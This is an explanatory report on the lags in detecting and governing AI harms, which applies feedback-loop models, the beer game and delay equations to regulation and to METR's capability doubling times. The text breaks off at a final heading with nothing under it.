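# Response delays and perception lags in detecting and governing AI harms

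## Feedback loops, delays and how they map onto AI oversight

The total lag between a harm and its correction consists of a perception lag and a response lag. The perception lag is the time between when a harm or dangerous capability arises and when someone able to act recognizes it. The response lag is the time from that recognition until a measure takes effect, including the time needed to decide, adopt a rule and wait through any transition period.

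Engineers encountered the problem of delayed feedback in machines that regulate themselves. In the 1950s Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began to apply their methods to companies, and Donella Meadows and others later extended the work to the world economy. Writers on technology policy separately identified a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma, which is that nobody knows a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and by the time people know them, changing it is hard. For artificial intelligence, the practical question is whether overseers can notice and correct a harm before it becomes too large or too entrenched to undo.

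### Stocks, flows and loops

Meadows, who worked on systems at MIT and then at Dartmouth College, explains the basics in her primer *Thinking in Systems* with a bathtub. The water in the tub is a stock, a quantity that accumulates over time. The tap and the drain control flows. The level rises when more water comes in than runs out, falls in the opposite case, and holds still when the two match, even though water passes through all the while:

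$$S(t+\Delta t) = S(t) + (\text{inflow} - \text{outflow})\,\Delta t$$

A tub holding 50 gallons takes ten minutes to empty through a drain that passes 5 gallons a minute, even though pulling the plug takes a second. Stocks change slowly even when flows change at once, and Meadows considers this a source of both trouble and safety. A country full of oil-burning furnaces cannot switch fuel quickly when the oil price jumps. But people can overpump a large aquifer for a long time before they damage it, which gives them time to change a bad policy.

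A bather at the taps wants the water at a certain depth, which is her target. The depth she believes it has reached is the perceived state, which can differ from the real one because she last looked a minute ago or because the room is full of steam. She turns the tap according to the gap between the target and the perceived state. The chain from the stock to her decision and back to the flows is a feedback loop, and it is called a balancing loop because it pushes the stock towards a target. A thermostat and its furnace form another balancing loop.

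Delay enters in two places. Suppose the bather sees the level as it was $\tau_p$ ago, and her turn of the tap reaches the tub only after a further $\tau_r$. If $S^{*}$ is the target and $k$ measures how hard she corrects, the level changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,\bigl[S^{*} - S(t-\tau_p-\tau_r)\bigr]$$

The bracket uses the level as it stood one total lag ago, so the correction ignores everything that has happened since. Correcting on old information can cause oscillation, in which the level repeatedly swings above and below the target, as it does for a car dealer in Meadows's book. No design removes the delay completely. As Meadows explains in the primer, feedback can affect only future behaviour, not the behaviour that produced the signal.

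A balancing loop can fail because its response is too weak, even when it isn't late. In Meadows's simulated house, the thermostat is set at 18°C, but the room settles slightly below that because heat leaks out while the furnace runs. On a very cold night in a leaky house, the room gets colder even though the signal is prompt and the furnace is running at full capacity. A fast regulator can fail in the same way if its response is too weak.

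A reinforcing loop works the other way: growth causes more growth. Money in a savings account earns interest, which then earns interest itself. In Meadows's example $100 becomes $126.82 after twelve years at 2 percent and $313.84 at 10 percent. The time a growing quantity takes to double, its doubling time, is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so money at 7 percent doubles in about ten years. (The shortcut holds for small rates. The exact figure is $\ln 2/\ln(1+r)$ periods, where $r$ is the growth rate as a fraction.)

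### From factory inventories to world models

Forrester became a professor at MIT's new management school in 1956 and, as Lane recounts in *Fons et origo* (2022), did not at first know what to do with the post. Then managers at General Electric asked him for advice about their Kentucky plant, where inventories kept swinging. He simulated the plant on paper, using feedback ideas from the theory of servomechanisms (devices that correct themselves by measuring their own error), and the simulation could account for the swings. He published the case in 1958 and the general method in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), which Lane treats as the founding work of system dynamics, the computer simulation of stocks, flows and delays.

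Ten years later, in *World Dynamics* (1971), Forrester applied the method to the world economy. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) treats his model, World2, as the start of global modelling. *The Limits to Growth* followed in 1972, with Meadows as lead author and a more detailed model, World3. The Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, statesmen and scientists, had commissioned the book. *A Synopsis*, a summary by Meadows, Randers and Meadows of the book's 2004 update, explains that World3 tracks stocks such as population, industrial capital, persistent pollution and cultivated land. The original book used the model to produce twelve scenarios running from 1900 to 2100.

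Critics have always questioned the numbers in this line of work. An early reviewer of *Industrial Dynamics* admired the approach but thought Forrester was cavalier about estimating his parameters. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) complains that some of World3's parameters were so sensitive that the modellers had to tune them to get the published curves, and that a model of ideas was presented as a scientific prediction. *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004) says the modellers never meant to forecast exact values, just as anyone can foresee that a ball thrown upwards will slow, turn and fall without being able to say how high it will go. That defence does not answer every criticism of the 1972 curves, but an account of AI oversight needs only the loops and the delays, which do not depend on World3's numbers.

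### Overshoot

To overshoot is to go past a safe limit without intending to. The 2004 *Limits to Growth* traces every case to the same three causes, which it calls "necessary and sufficient": something is growing or moving fast, there is a limit beyond which it cannot safely go, and the people or mechanisms meant to keep it within that limit perceive or respond late, or wrongly.

The claim that motion, a limit and a delay are "sufficient" for overshoot is a little too strong, as the authors' own example shows. A driver with a fogged windscreen relies on a passenger to tell her where the stoplight is. The short delay can make her overshoot the light unless she has slowed down to allow for it. Overshoot happens only when the distance covered during the total lag is greater than the distance that remained when the lag began. Reducing either the lag or the speed therefore makes overshoot less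 likely.

In their synopsis, Meadows and colleagues attribute the delays to inattention, faulty data, a false theory about how the system responds, deliberate efforts to mislead, and momentum that keeps the system from stopping quickly. The book's list omits deception, although the stoplight example includes a lying passenger, and adds slow reflexes and "a cumbersome or quarrelling bureaucracy". Inattention, faulty data and deception mostly lengthen the perception lag, while bureaucracy and momentum lengthen the response lag. A false theory can lengthen either. For example, fishing fleet owners who judge the future by recent catches do not see the trouble coming, while a driver who misjudges the ice sees the light but brakes too late.

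Two chemical cases from the 2004 book show that delays can occur at different stages. Industry began to produce PCBs, oily compounds for electrical equipment, in 1929. In 1966 a Danish researcher, Soren Jensen, was looking for the pesticide DDT in the environment and found that PCBs were widespread too. Many countries banned them from the 1970s, so most of the delay came before anyone noticed the problem. In the other case, a long delay followed the ban. Dutch growers used a soil disinfectant heavily from the 1960s, and it was banned in 1990. A calculation made the next year showed that its concentration in groundwater would peak in 2020 or later, because the chemical already in the soil was still moving down.

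The outcome of an overshoot depends on whether the damage is reversible. People in New England several times built more sawmills than the forests could supply, then closed them and waited decades for the trees to grow back. Other damage, such as the extinction of a species, is permanent. The source uses the word "collapse" only for cases where the overshoot itself reduces the support that the growing thing needs.

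### The AI oversight loop

For AI the corresponding loop has these stages:

capability → deployment → harm → recognised harm → decision → rule in force → changed deployment

A developer builds a model with a new capability. Companies and individuals use it, and some uses cause harm. Eventually someone able to act learns of the harm, a legislature or regulator decides what to do, and a rule comes into force. Developers and users then change what they deploy, which closes the feedback loop by changing later harm. If the rule works, the loop is a balancing one.

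The perception lag is the time between a harm occurring and someone recognising it. Where the danger lies in what a model could do, the lag starts when the model gains the capability, and a test before release can end it before anyone is hurt. The response lag runs from recognition until deployment changes, so passing a rule that does not yet bind anyone does not end it. Some feedback loops are much shorter than the one through a legislature. For example, a developer can quickly revise certain technical restrictions on its own model.

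Deployment also brings in money, which pays for more capability. This is a reinforcing loop, much like the one Meadows draws for factories and investment. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, report that the computing power used to train AI models grew on average four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, which means it doubled every five to six months. Computing power is an input, not a measure of harm, but it gives some idea of how fast this loop runs.

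The closest published match to this division is in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which is about robots and other machines that run on AI. Liu separates an observational lag (how long until deployment and its effects on work become reliably visible), an institutional lag (how long until institutions begin a substantive response to a verified signal) and a distributive lag (how long until support reaches the workers or regions affected). The observational lag is a perception lag, and the other two fall within the response lag. Liu's institutional lag ends sooner than the response lag in this report, because opening a formal regulatory review is enough to end it. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end it.

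Liu's warehouse example shows how a perception lag can persist even when statistics are readily available. Mobile robots take over the carrying, while workers still pick, pack and check. Employment figures show that the workers still have jobs but generally don't capture changes in their tasks, pace or hours. Liu also warns against judging a sector by its response speed alone, because it may respond quickly to the deployments it can see while most go unreported.

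A lag does not by itself prove that anything will go wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the mismatch as

$$\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{capability}}$ is the typical time before a system already in use changes again in a way that matters, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$ is the time people need to evaluate such a change and get a sufficient response working. The paper limits what it concludes from the inequality because existing restrictions may already cover a change, the change may be small, and a developer can delay deployment until the response is ready. The worrying case is repeated deployment of consequential changes before anyone can assess or constrain their effects. Whether that happens depends on actual practice and cannot be determined from the inequality.

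### Where the comparison is loose

Unlike the water in a bathtub, AI harm consists of many quantities with no common unit. Kasirzadeh, who applies the systems analysis of Forrester and Meadows to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), lists harms including false content, cyber attacks, leaks of personal data, discrimination, surveillance, energy use and the displacement of workers. The World3 model had a similar problem with pollution and used two aggregate pollutants to represent hundreds. It is hard to see what could similarly represent both a biased decision and a stolen password. Kasirzadeh's paper does suggest one candidate for a single stock, the resilience of society, which many small disruptions might wear down until a final shock causes an irreversible collapse. But there is no agreed way to measure resilience. In practice, each perception or response lag is specific to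 one kind of harm and one authority, so a single figure for "AI" would be an average of largely unrelated lags.

AI policy also has no agreed target, unlike a thermostat set to 18°C. Kolt and colleagues observe that scholars and practitioners fiercely dispute the goals, scope and timing of regulation. Even laws that provide for their own revision tend not to state what evidence should prompt it. For example, they find it unclear what information the European Union would need before adding a use of AI to the high-risk list in its AI Act or removing one. Some of the apparent slowness in the response is therefore disagreement about the target, which faster reporting will not shorten by much. The limit is also uncertain, whereas the driver in the stoplight example knows that there is a light and what it means.

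The third difficulty is that the people being regulated react to the regulator. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that firms split or relabel systems to stay under a legal threshold, shift functions to other jurisdictions, or pass risk to users further down the chain. The working paper draws on complex systems theory and does not count how often this happens, so it is better support for the mechanism than for any claim about its size. Forrester and Meadows also describe people, such as managers and farmers, who respond to signals. But these reactions make the simple thermostat model inadequate, because the regulator's view of the harm can now be wrong as well as late. A regulator who watches only the regulated uses would see recorded harm fall and ease off, while the harm continued where nobody was measuring it.

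## How delayed correction produces oscillation

A balancing loop that acts on old information can swing around its target instead of settling there, and a stronger reaction can make the swings larger. Meadows shows both effects with a simulated car dealer in *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, a chapter of *Thinking in Systems*. The dealer wants enough cars on her lot to cover ten days of sales. The only disturbance is a permanent 10 percent increase in sales on day 25.

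### The car dealer

In a version without delays, the inventory adjusts to the higher rate of sales. Meadows then adds three delays that a real dealer would face. The dealer averages sales over the past five days so she doesn't react to a random fluctuation. She makes up only a third of any shortfall with each order, which spreads the adjustment over about three days, and the factory takes five days to deliver.

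Now the inventory swings. Suppose the dealer used to sell 20 cars a day and kept 200 on the lot. After the rise she sells 22 a day and needs 220. The cars now arriving are ones she ordered before the rise, so the lot loses two cars a day. Once she concludes from the average that the rise is real, she orders enough to cover the new sales plus a third of the shortfall. Those cars take five days to arrive, and the lot keeps shrinking in the meantime, so she orders still more.

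Then the large orders arrive, deliveries exceed sales, and the inventory climbs past the target. The dealer sees the surplus and cuts her orders, but cars from several days of large orders are still on their way. The surplus grows and she cuts again, until she is ordering fewer cars than she sells. Five days later those small orders arrive, and the lot runs short again. Customers have not changed their behaviour since day 25, so every later swing comes from the dealer's own corrections.

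She decides to react faster. Meadows tries this in two ways:

- The dealer averages sales over two days instead of five. This changes little, and the swings get slightly worse.
- She makes up shortfalls in two days instead of three. The swings get much worse.

"High leverage, wrong direction," the dealer concludes. When she instead slows her response and takes six days to make up a shortfall, the swings die down quickly and the inventory settles at its new level.

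A simple calculation shows why the response time matters so much. Suppose sales are steady and the lot is 30 cars short. Besides replacing what she sells, the dealer orders a third of the gap, 10 cars, each day. No extra car arrives for five days, so she sees the same gap of 30 each day and orders another 10. By the time the first 10 arrive, she has ordered 50 cars to fill a gap of 30. The table gives the same calculation for the other response times, next to the results of Meadows's simulation.

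| Response time | Extra cars ordered each day at first | Extra cars ordered before any arrive | Largest surplus that follows | Swings in Meadows's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 5 | 25 | about 8 | die down quickly |
| 3 days | 10 | 50 | 30 | continue |
| 2 days | 15 | 75 | about 53 | much larger |

With a response time of six days, the dealer still ends up with slightly too many cars, because she keeps ordering while the first 25 arrive, but the error shrinks with each swing. With a response time of two days, a shortage of 30 cars turns into a surplus of more than 50.

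Meadows's "response delay" therefore measures the share of the gap that the dealer orders each day, not a period of waiting, and a shorter delay means a larger share. The response lag in AI oversight corresponds instead to the five-day delivery delay, which Meadows considers the most important delay in the system, although the dealer has no control over it.

In the test with the shorter averaging period, the dealer's correction still overshoots because the averaging lies outside the loop that runs from stock to order to delivery and back to stock. She averages only her sales, and her stock does not affect how many cars customers want. A shorter average tells her about the jump in sales sooner and more abruptly. She can count the cars on the lot whenever she likes, but an overseer of AI usually has no up-to-date count of the harm itself. In that case the perception lag is inside the loop and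 adds to the response lag, so noticing harm sooner does reduce the swings.

### How much delay a loop can tolerate

Let $u$ be the gap between a quantity and its target, $b$ the strength of the correction (the share of the gap that it removes per unit of time), and $\tau$ the total lag. The simplest equation for delayed correction is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -b\,u(t-\tau)$$

This is the bather's equation from the previous section, with the gap in place of the water level and $b$ in place of $k$. The negative sign means that a surplus pushes the quantity down and a shortage pushes it up. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) describes it as arguably the simplest delay differential equation that isn't trivial, and sets out how its solutions behave. Everything depends on the product $b\tau$:

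- If $b\tau \le 1/e \approx 0.37$, a gap that starts out constant closes smoothly, without crossing the target.
- If $1/e < b\tau < \pi/2 \approx 1.57$, the quantity swings around the target, but the swings shrink and die away.
- If $b\tau = \pi/2$, the quantity can swing for ever at a constant size.
- If $b\tau > \pi/2$, the swings grow.

The product is the amount of correction someone starts during one lag, while the gap still looks unchanged, divided by the size of the gap. For the dealer who orders a third of the gap each day and waits five days, it is 5/3, so she ordered 50 cars for a gap of 30.

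*On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (2014) shows that both limits follow from elementary mathematics. Try a solution of the form $u = e^{\lambda t}$. Substituting it into the equation gives

$$\lambda = -b\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

A smooth return to the target needs a negative real $\lambda$. Substituting $\lambda = -s$, with $s$ positive, turns the condition into $b = s\,e^{-s\tau}$. The right-hand side is largest at $s = 1/\tau$, where it equals $1/(e\tau)$. If $b$ is larger than that, no such $s$ exists and the quantity must cross its target repeatedly. The lower limit is therefore $b\tau = 1/e$.

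For the upper limit, look for a swing of constant size by setting $\lambda = i\omega$, where $\omega$ is the speed of the swing. The real and imaginary parts of the equation then require

$$\cos\omega\tau = 0, \qquad \omega = b\sin\omega\tau$$

The smallest delay that satisfies both conditions has $\omega\tau = \pi/2$ and $\omega = b$, so $b\tau = \pi/2$. One full oscillation takes $2\pi/\omega = 4\tau$. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) reaches the same limit and period for a model of growing roots, and *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives them for the general equation.

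The period of four lags helps explain why the swings persist at this point. The correction responds to where the quantity stood one lag, or a quarter of a swing, earlier. When the quantity reaches its target, the correction is still responding to when the quantity was furthest away, so it pushes at full strength when no push is needed and the quantity overshoots.

Suppose an authority's measures remove a tenth of the gap each month, so that $b = 0.1$, a value chosen for illustration and not estimated from any real regulator. The harm settles without swinging if the total lag is at most about 3.7 months. With a lag between 3.7 and 15.7 months, it swings but eventually settles. With a longer lag, the swings grow. At the 15.7-month limit, one full swing takes about 63 months, so someone with two years of data might see only a rise or a fall and not suspect a cycle.

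If the authority doubles its strength to $b = 0.2$, both limits halve, to about 1.8 and 7.9 months. With a lag of 12 months, the swings would then grow instead of dying away, even though the lag has not changed. To avoid swings altogether with that lag, the authority could remove no more than about 3 percent of the gap each month.

A cautious correction can be faster than that figure suggests. At the lower limit, where $s = 1/\tau$, the gap eventually shrinks to about 37 percent of its size over each lag. No other choice of $b$ makes this equation settle faster in the long run, because a weaker correction closes the gap more slowly and a stronger one overshoots repeatedly. The lag therefore limits how quickly the loop can settle, and only a shorter lag raises that limit. "Respond faster" can mean shortening $\tau$, which makes the loop more stable, or raising $b$, which makes it less stable.

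Meadows's dealer roughly fits these limits. With a five-day delivery, response times of six, three and two days give values for $b\tau$ of about 0.83, 1.67 and 2.5, against the limit of 1.57. The match cannot be exact, since the dealer places separate orders and can't order fewer than zero cars. In practice, constraints like these also stop the swings from growing forever, which the equation alone would allow. The equation also assumes that only the correction changes the gap, whereas a harm that grows by itself widens the gap while the correction is on its way.

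### The beer game and the orders people forget

The dealer could have avoided most of her trouble without slowing down if she had subtracted the cars already on order before ordering more. An experiment at MIT suggests that people often fail to do this. The experiment, reported in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), used the beer distribution game, a board game MIT developed to teach management students about economic dynamics.

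Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews it. Orders take time to travel up the chain, and beer takes time to travel down. Each player pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1.00 a week for every case of unfilled orders. Players each put a dollar into a kitty, and the team with the lowest total costs wins it.

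At the start each player holds 12 cases, and four cases a week pass through every stage. In week 5 customer demand rises to eight cases a week and stays there. Only the retailer sees this, because the rules forbid players to communicate. Sterman told the players that the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so they would not change their behaviour as the end approached.

He collected the records of 48 games with 192 players over four years. The players kept their own accounts, and discarding games with significant bookkeeping errors left 11 games with 44 players, including students at MIT's business school and company executives. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings and higher costs, so the remaining sample probably makes the players look a little better than they were.

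The average team spent $2,028, against a benchmark of $204. The benchmark is the lowest cost Sterman obtained by simulating a simple ordering rule with no more information than the players had, so a perfect manager might have spent even less. In every game, a single increase of four cases a week in customer orders also produced large swings, with an average period of 21 weeks. The swings grew as they moved up the chain, and at their peak the factory's orders had risen by an average of 28 cases a week.

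To find out why, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

$$O_t = \max\bigl(0,\; L_t + \alpha\,[\,S' - S_t - \beta\,P_t\,]\bigr)$$

Here $O_t$ is the player's order, $L_t$ the demand the player expects, $S_t$ the stock in hand (negative if there is a backlog), and $P_t$ the pipeline of beer ordered but not yet received. $S'$ is the level the player aims for, $\alpha$ is the share of the gap that the player orders each week, and $\beta$ is the share of the pipeline that the player takes into account. A player with $\beta = 0$ ignores the pipeline and keeps ordering to fill the same gap until the beer arrives.

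On average, the rule explained 71 percent of the variation in players' orders. The average $\beta$, the fraction of the pipeline that a player took into account, was only 0.34, and five of the 44 players had a $\beta$ above two-thirds.

Two factories in the experiment show how accounting for the pipeline affects orders. The player at the "Grizzly" team's factory ordered about two-thirds of the gap each week and ignored the pipeline completely. Production took three weeks, so the player ordered two-thirds of the missing beer three times before any arrived. Orders peaked at 50 cases a week, though the distributor had never asked for more than about 20, and the factory's stock later reached 69. The "Suds" factory had a more erratic distributor, whose orders peaked at 50, but its player counted the whole pipeline. This player cut orders before the backlog peaked, because enough beer was already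 coming, and the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

The Suds player also corrected more gently, by about a third of the gap a week, so the comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of counting the pipeline, but Sterman's simulations do. The best-performing version of the rule had $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, so it ordered the entire gap every week, minus everything already on order. The most aggressive correction was safe in these conditions because stock plus pipeline rises as soon as the manager places an order. A manager who orders based on that total therefore has no delivery delay in the feedback loop, even though the beer takes just as long to arrive.

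In *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, Sterman (2015) explains that when demand jumps, stock falls before production can catch up, so production must later exceed demand to rebuild it. This temporary excess is unavoidable, but repeated swings appear only if the manager at least partly ignores the delay. In his example, a simulated factory takes eight weeks to make its product and counts its unfinished goods when deciding how much more to start. After a 20 percent jump in orders, it raises production starts by more than 42 percent at the peak, then settles without oscillating. Sterman also reviews later experiments by several groups, which found the same neglect of the pipeline, often when the experimenters had displayed it prominently.

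Players rarely recognised what they had done. After the game Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, and most drew a curve that rose to a peak and then fell, although demand had stepped up once and stayed flat. Many thought they needed better forecasts, but Sterman points out that a perfect forecast would not stop a manager who ignores the pipeline from ordering too much.

### Rules that are adopted but not yet in force

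In AI policy, the counterparts of beer on order are rules that legislatures have adopted but that do not yet bind anyone, technical standards that committees are still drafting, and safeguards that companies have promised but not yet built.

Suppose a legislature passes a law against AI-assisted fraud that takes effect in two years. A year later, the number of victims is as high as before because the law has not yet changed anything. Legislators who look only at the current number conclude that they did too little and pass a second, stricter law. When both laws take effect, together with whatever banks and developers have done in the meantime, the combined restrictions may go well beyond what anyone intended. Companies complain, the legislature postpones or repeals some of the restrictions, and fraud later rises again. We would have to check the record of actual rules to know whether AI policy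 has swung like this. But the remedy in the beer game also applies here, which is to estimate how much harm would remain once the measures already adopted take effect, and to legislate only for that remainder.

Unlike a case of beer on order, however, a pending rule may lose some of its effect, because a government can amend it, postpone it or fail to enforce it. An overseer who counted every pending rule at full value would therefore do too little rather than too much. A sensible estimate weights each rule by its likely effect, which is hard to know for a new technology.

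Knowing what corrections are already under way may be just as hard. Sterman doubts that managers in real companies forget their own orders, and he attributes the problem in real markets to aggregation. Each firm knows what it has ordered or started to build, but not what its competitors have. Commercial construction, where projects take years, is one of his examples of an unstable market. AI oversight has a similar structure, since national legislatures, state governments, courts and developers can all be preparing responses to the same harm. Their combined response can be too large even if each accounts perfectly for its own pending measures.

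### A regulator that acts on old data

Unlike players in the beer game, who respond only to stock and orders, companies and users respond to enforcement, and may take more risks when a regulator seems inattentive. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models this situation and is meant to apply to institutions ranging from content moderators to financial supervisors.

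In the model, a fraction $x$ of a population behaves in a way that the institution punishes. Itkin calls this behaviour "radical"; for a regulator it could stand for breaking a rule. Radical behaviour brings an advantage $a$ over conforming, and a punishment costs $C$. The institution punishes with a probability $p$ that rises with the radical fraction, but it sees that fraction as it stood $\Delta$ ago:

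$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,\bigl[a - C\,p\bigl(x(t-\Delta)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Radical behaviour spreads when the expected punishment is smaller than the advantage and declines when it is larger. The punishment equals the advantage at a level $x^{*}$ where $p(x^{*}) = a/C$. If the institution reacts without delay, the population returns to $x^{*}$ after any small disturbance.

Near that level, the model reduces to the delay equation above, with

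$$b = C\,x^{*}(1-x^{*})\,p'(x^{*})$$

where $p'(x^{*})$ is the steepness of the institution's response. The critical delay is therefore

$$\Delta_c = \frac{\pi}{2\,C\,x^{*}(1-x^{*})\,p'(x^{*})}$$

Itkin models $p$ as an S-shaped curve with sharpness $k$. A low $k$ means enforcement increases gradually as violations become more common, and a high $k$ means the institution tolerates violations up to a threshold and then cracks down. A sharper response makes $p'$ larger and so shortens the critical delay. In his worked example, with $a = 2$, $C = 7$, $k = 10$ and a threshold of 0.72, the critical delay is about 0.47 units of time. Putting $k = 20$ into the same formula gives about 0.25. Itkin proves that beyond the critical delay the radical fraction settles into swings of limited size, which are small just past that point and larger at longer delays.

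He then tests the idea in a simulation with 240 agents in six loosely connected communities. At each of 500 steps an agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour, and the institution punishes according to an old reading of the overall activity. Itkin compares populations of three kinds:

- **Fixed** agents choose at random with constant probabilities and ignore the institution.
- **Reactive** agents follow the current signal, becoming more radical when the alarm is low, and remember nothing.
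- **Learning** agents use Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays off in each situation, including past punishments.

He runs each combination of agents and delay 50 times and counts a run as a "runaway" if more than 40 percent of agents are radical at any point in its second half.

| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
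| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents are stable without delay, but most of their runs become runaways once the delay reaches three steps. They become more radical whenever the alarm is low, and the punishment arrives after many have already done so. The crackdown then lowers the alarm, and the agents radicalize again. Learning agents hold back somewhat because they remember earlier punishments. In a separate test with learning agents and the delay fixed at 15 steps, sharpening the institution's response from $k = 3$ to $k = 40$ raised the share of runaways from 16 to 64 percent. Half of that increase came between $k = 7$ and $k = 10$.

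Itkin concludes that institutions should prefer gradual responses to sharp thresholds. His model gives a reason for the advice, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper is by one independent researcher, it contains no data from real regulators, and its time steps do not correspond to days or months. He deliberately chose settings where the theory predicted instability, so the percentages do not measure how common such failures are. They also depend on the definition of a runaway. At a delay of 20 steps, the reactive figure falls to 64 percent if the threshold is 50 percent radical agents and rises to 100 percent if it is 30 percent.

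Itkin acknowledges that the fixed agents were immune by design, because agents who ignore the institution are not part of a feedback loop. Learning did not always help, since learning agents were less stable than reactive ones when there was no delay. When Itkin gave the institution a learning regulator, runaways fell from 32 to 20 percent of runs and the share with milder swings rose from 32 to 40 percent. With 50 runs per condition, however, the drop in runaways could be due to chance.

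*A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) finds the same limit of $\pi/2$ in another abstract model, and also interprets it as institutional correction that comes too late to stabilise a society. This adds little independent support, because both models reduce to the same delay equation near their balance point and therefore must have the same limit.

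### When delay does no harm

Some feedback loops stay stable however long the delay. Itkin himself cites Iijima's 2012 finding that a mixed balance remains stable under any delay in a class of models where populations adjust their strategies in discrete steps. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* describes a variant of the simple delay equation whose target also stays stable however late the feedback arrives.

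A small change to the equation shows one way in which this can happen. Suppose that part of the correction acts at once, with strength $a$, and the rest acts after the lag, with strength $b$:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -a\,u(t) - b\,u(t-\tau)$$

A swing of constant size at speed $\omega$ would now require $\omega^2 + a^2 = b^2$. If the prompt correction is at least as strong as the late one ($a \ge b$), no positive $\omega$ satisfies this, and the loop stays stable however long the lag. In AI oversight, the prompt correction could be a developer adjusting a deployed model within days, and the late one a law that takes years. Growing swings are then a risk mainly where most of the correction has to come from the slow response.

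## How far a growing risk moves during a delay

A harm that grows by itself gets worse throughout the total lag, so by the time a measure takes effect, the harm is larger than the one the authority saw and designed the measure for.

### The growth factor

Suppose a quantity stands at $x_0$ and doubles every $T$. After a time $t$ it has doubled $t/T$ times:

$$x(t) = x_0\,2^{t/T}$$

Over a total lag $\tau$ it therefore grows by the factor

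$$F = 2^{\tau/T}$$

Now let $D$ be the danger level, the most harm that society is willing to accept. If an overseer waits until her reading shows $D$, her response takes effect when the quantity is at $F \times D$. To be in time, she has to act when the reading shows

$$A = \frac{D}{F} = \frac{D}{2^{\tau/T}}$$

Because of the perception lag, the true level is already above $A$ when she sees that reading. The formula also assumes that the response stops the growth as soon as it takes effect, so a weaker response needs an even lower alarm level.

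The table shows the growth factor for three lags and three doubling times. The figures in brackets are the alarm level as a share of the danger level. The lags range from a quick administrative response to slow legislation.

| Total lag | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.12 (89%) | 1.09 (92%) | 1.05 (95%) |
| 12 months | 17 (6%) | 8 (12.5%) | 3.3 (30%) |
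| 24 months | about 300 (0.3%) | 64 (1.6%) | 11 (9%) |

If a harm doubles every four months, an overseer with a lag of 15 days can wait until it is close to the danger level, but one with a lag of 24 months has to act when it reaches 1.6 percent of that level. At that point the harm may be hard to tell from noise, and it may never reach the danger level, since few things keep doubling for long. An alarm set that low will produce false alarms, and the people burdened by the response will cite them.

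Because the risk grows exponentially during the lag, halving the lag reduces the growth factor to its square root. With a four-month doubling time, cutting the lag from 24 months to 12 cuts the factor from 64 to 8. Lengthening the doubling time to eight months instead would have the same effect, and Meadows generally preferred slowing growth to shortening the lag. If the doubling time stayed at four months, a society that found it could tolerate ten times as much harm would gain only about 13 months before reaching its limit.

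In older problems of growth and delay, the growing quantity changed far less during the delay. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years and grows by only 6 percent during a two-year lag. Meadows remarked that chaos in the world model, meaning irregular behaviour that nobody can predict far ahead, would require an economy that doubled within a year. All three doubling times in the table are shorter than a year, but they describe the tasks that AI models can complete, not the size of an economy.

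### Where the doubling times come from

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, gives AI models a set of software tasks and finds out how long skilled people take over the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time of the tasks that it completes half the time. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* update of January 2026, METR (2026) gave three doubling times for the horizon of the leading models, depending on where the trend starts:

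- 196 days for the full series since 2019, which METR rounds to seven months. (The unrounded figure would raise the 24-month factor from 11 to 13.)
- 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval from 107 to 161 days.
- 89 days since 2024.

The middle figure is close to the four months that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for the plot. Four months seems the best single value because the 89-day trend uses the shortest period of data.

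An error in the doubling time produces a larger error in the growth factor. Across METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, the 24-month factor ranges from 23 to 114. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the 24-month factor from about 105 to about 300.

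The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested. Even a 10 percent error in a four-month doubling time would put the 24-month growth factor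 anywhere between 44 and 102.

Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least reliable. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It later called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. In January, it estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. If the true value was 729 minutes, an alarm tied to the central estimate would go off nearly five months late at a four-month doubling time. The alarm level therefore needs to be lowered for measurement error as well as for the lag.

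### When no strength of correction is enough

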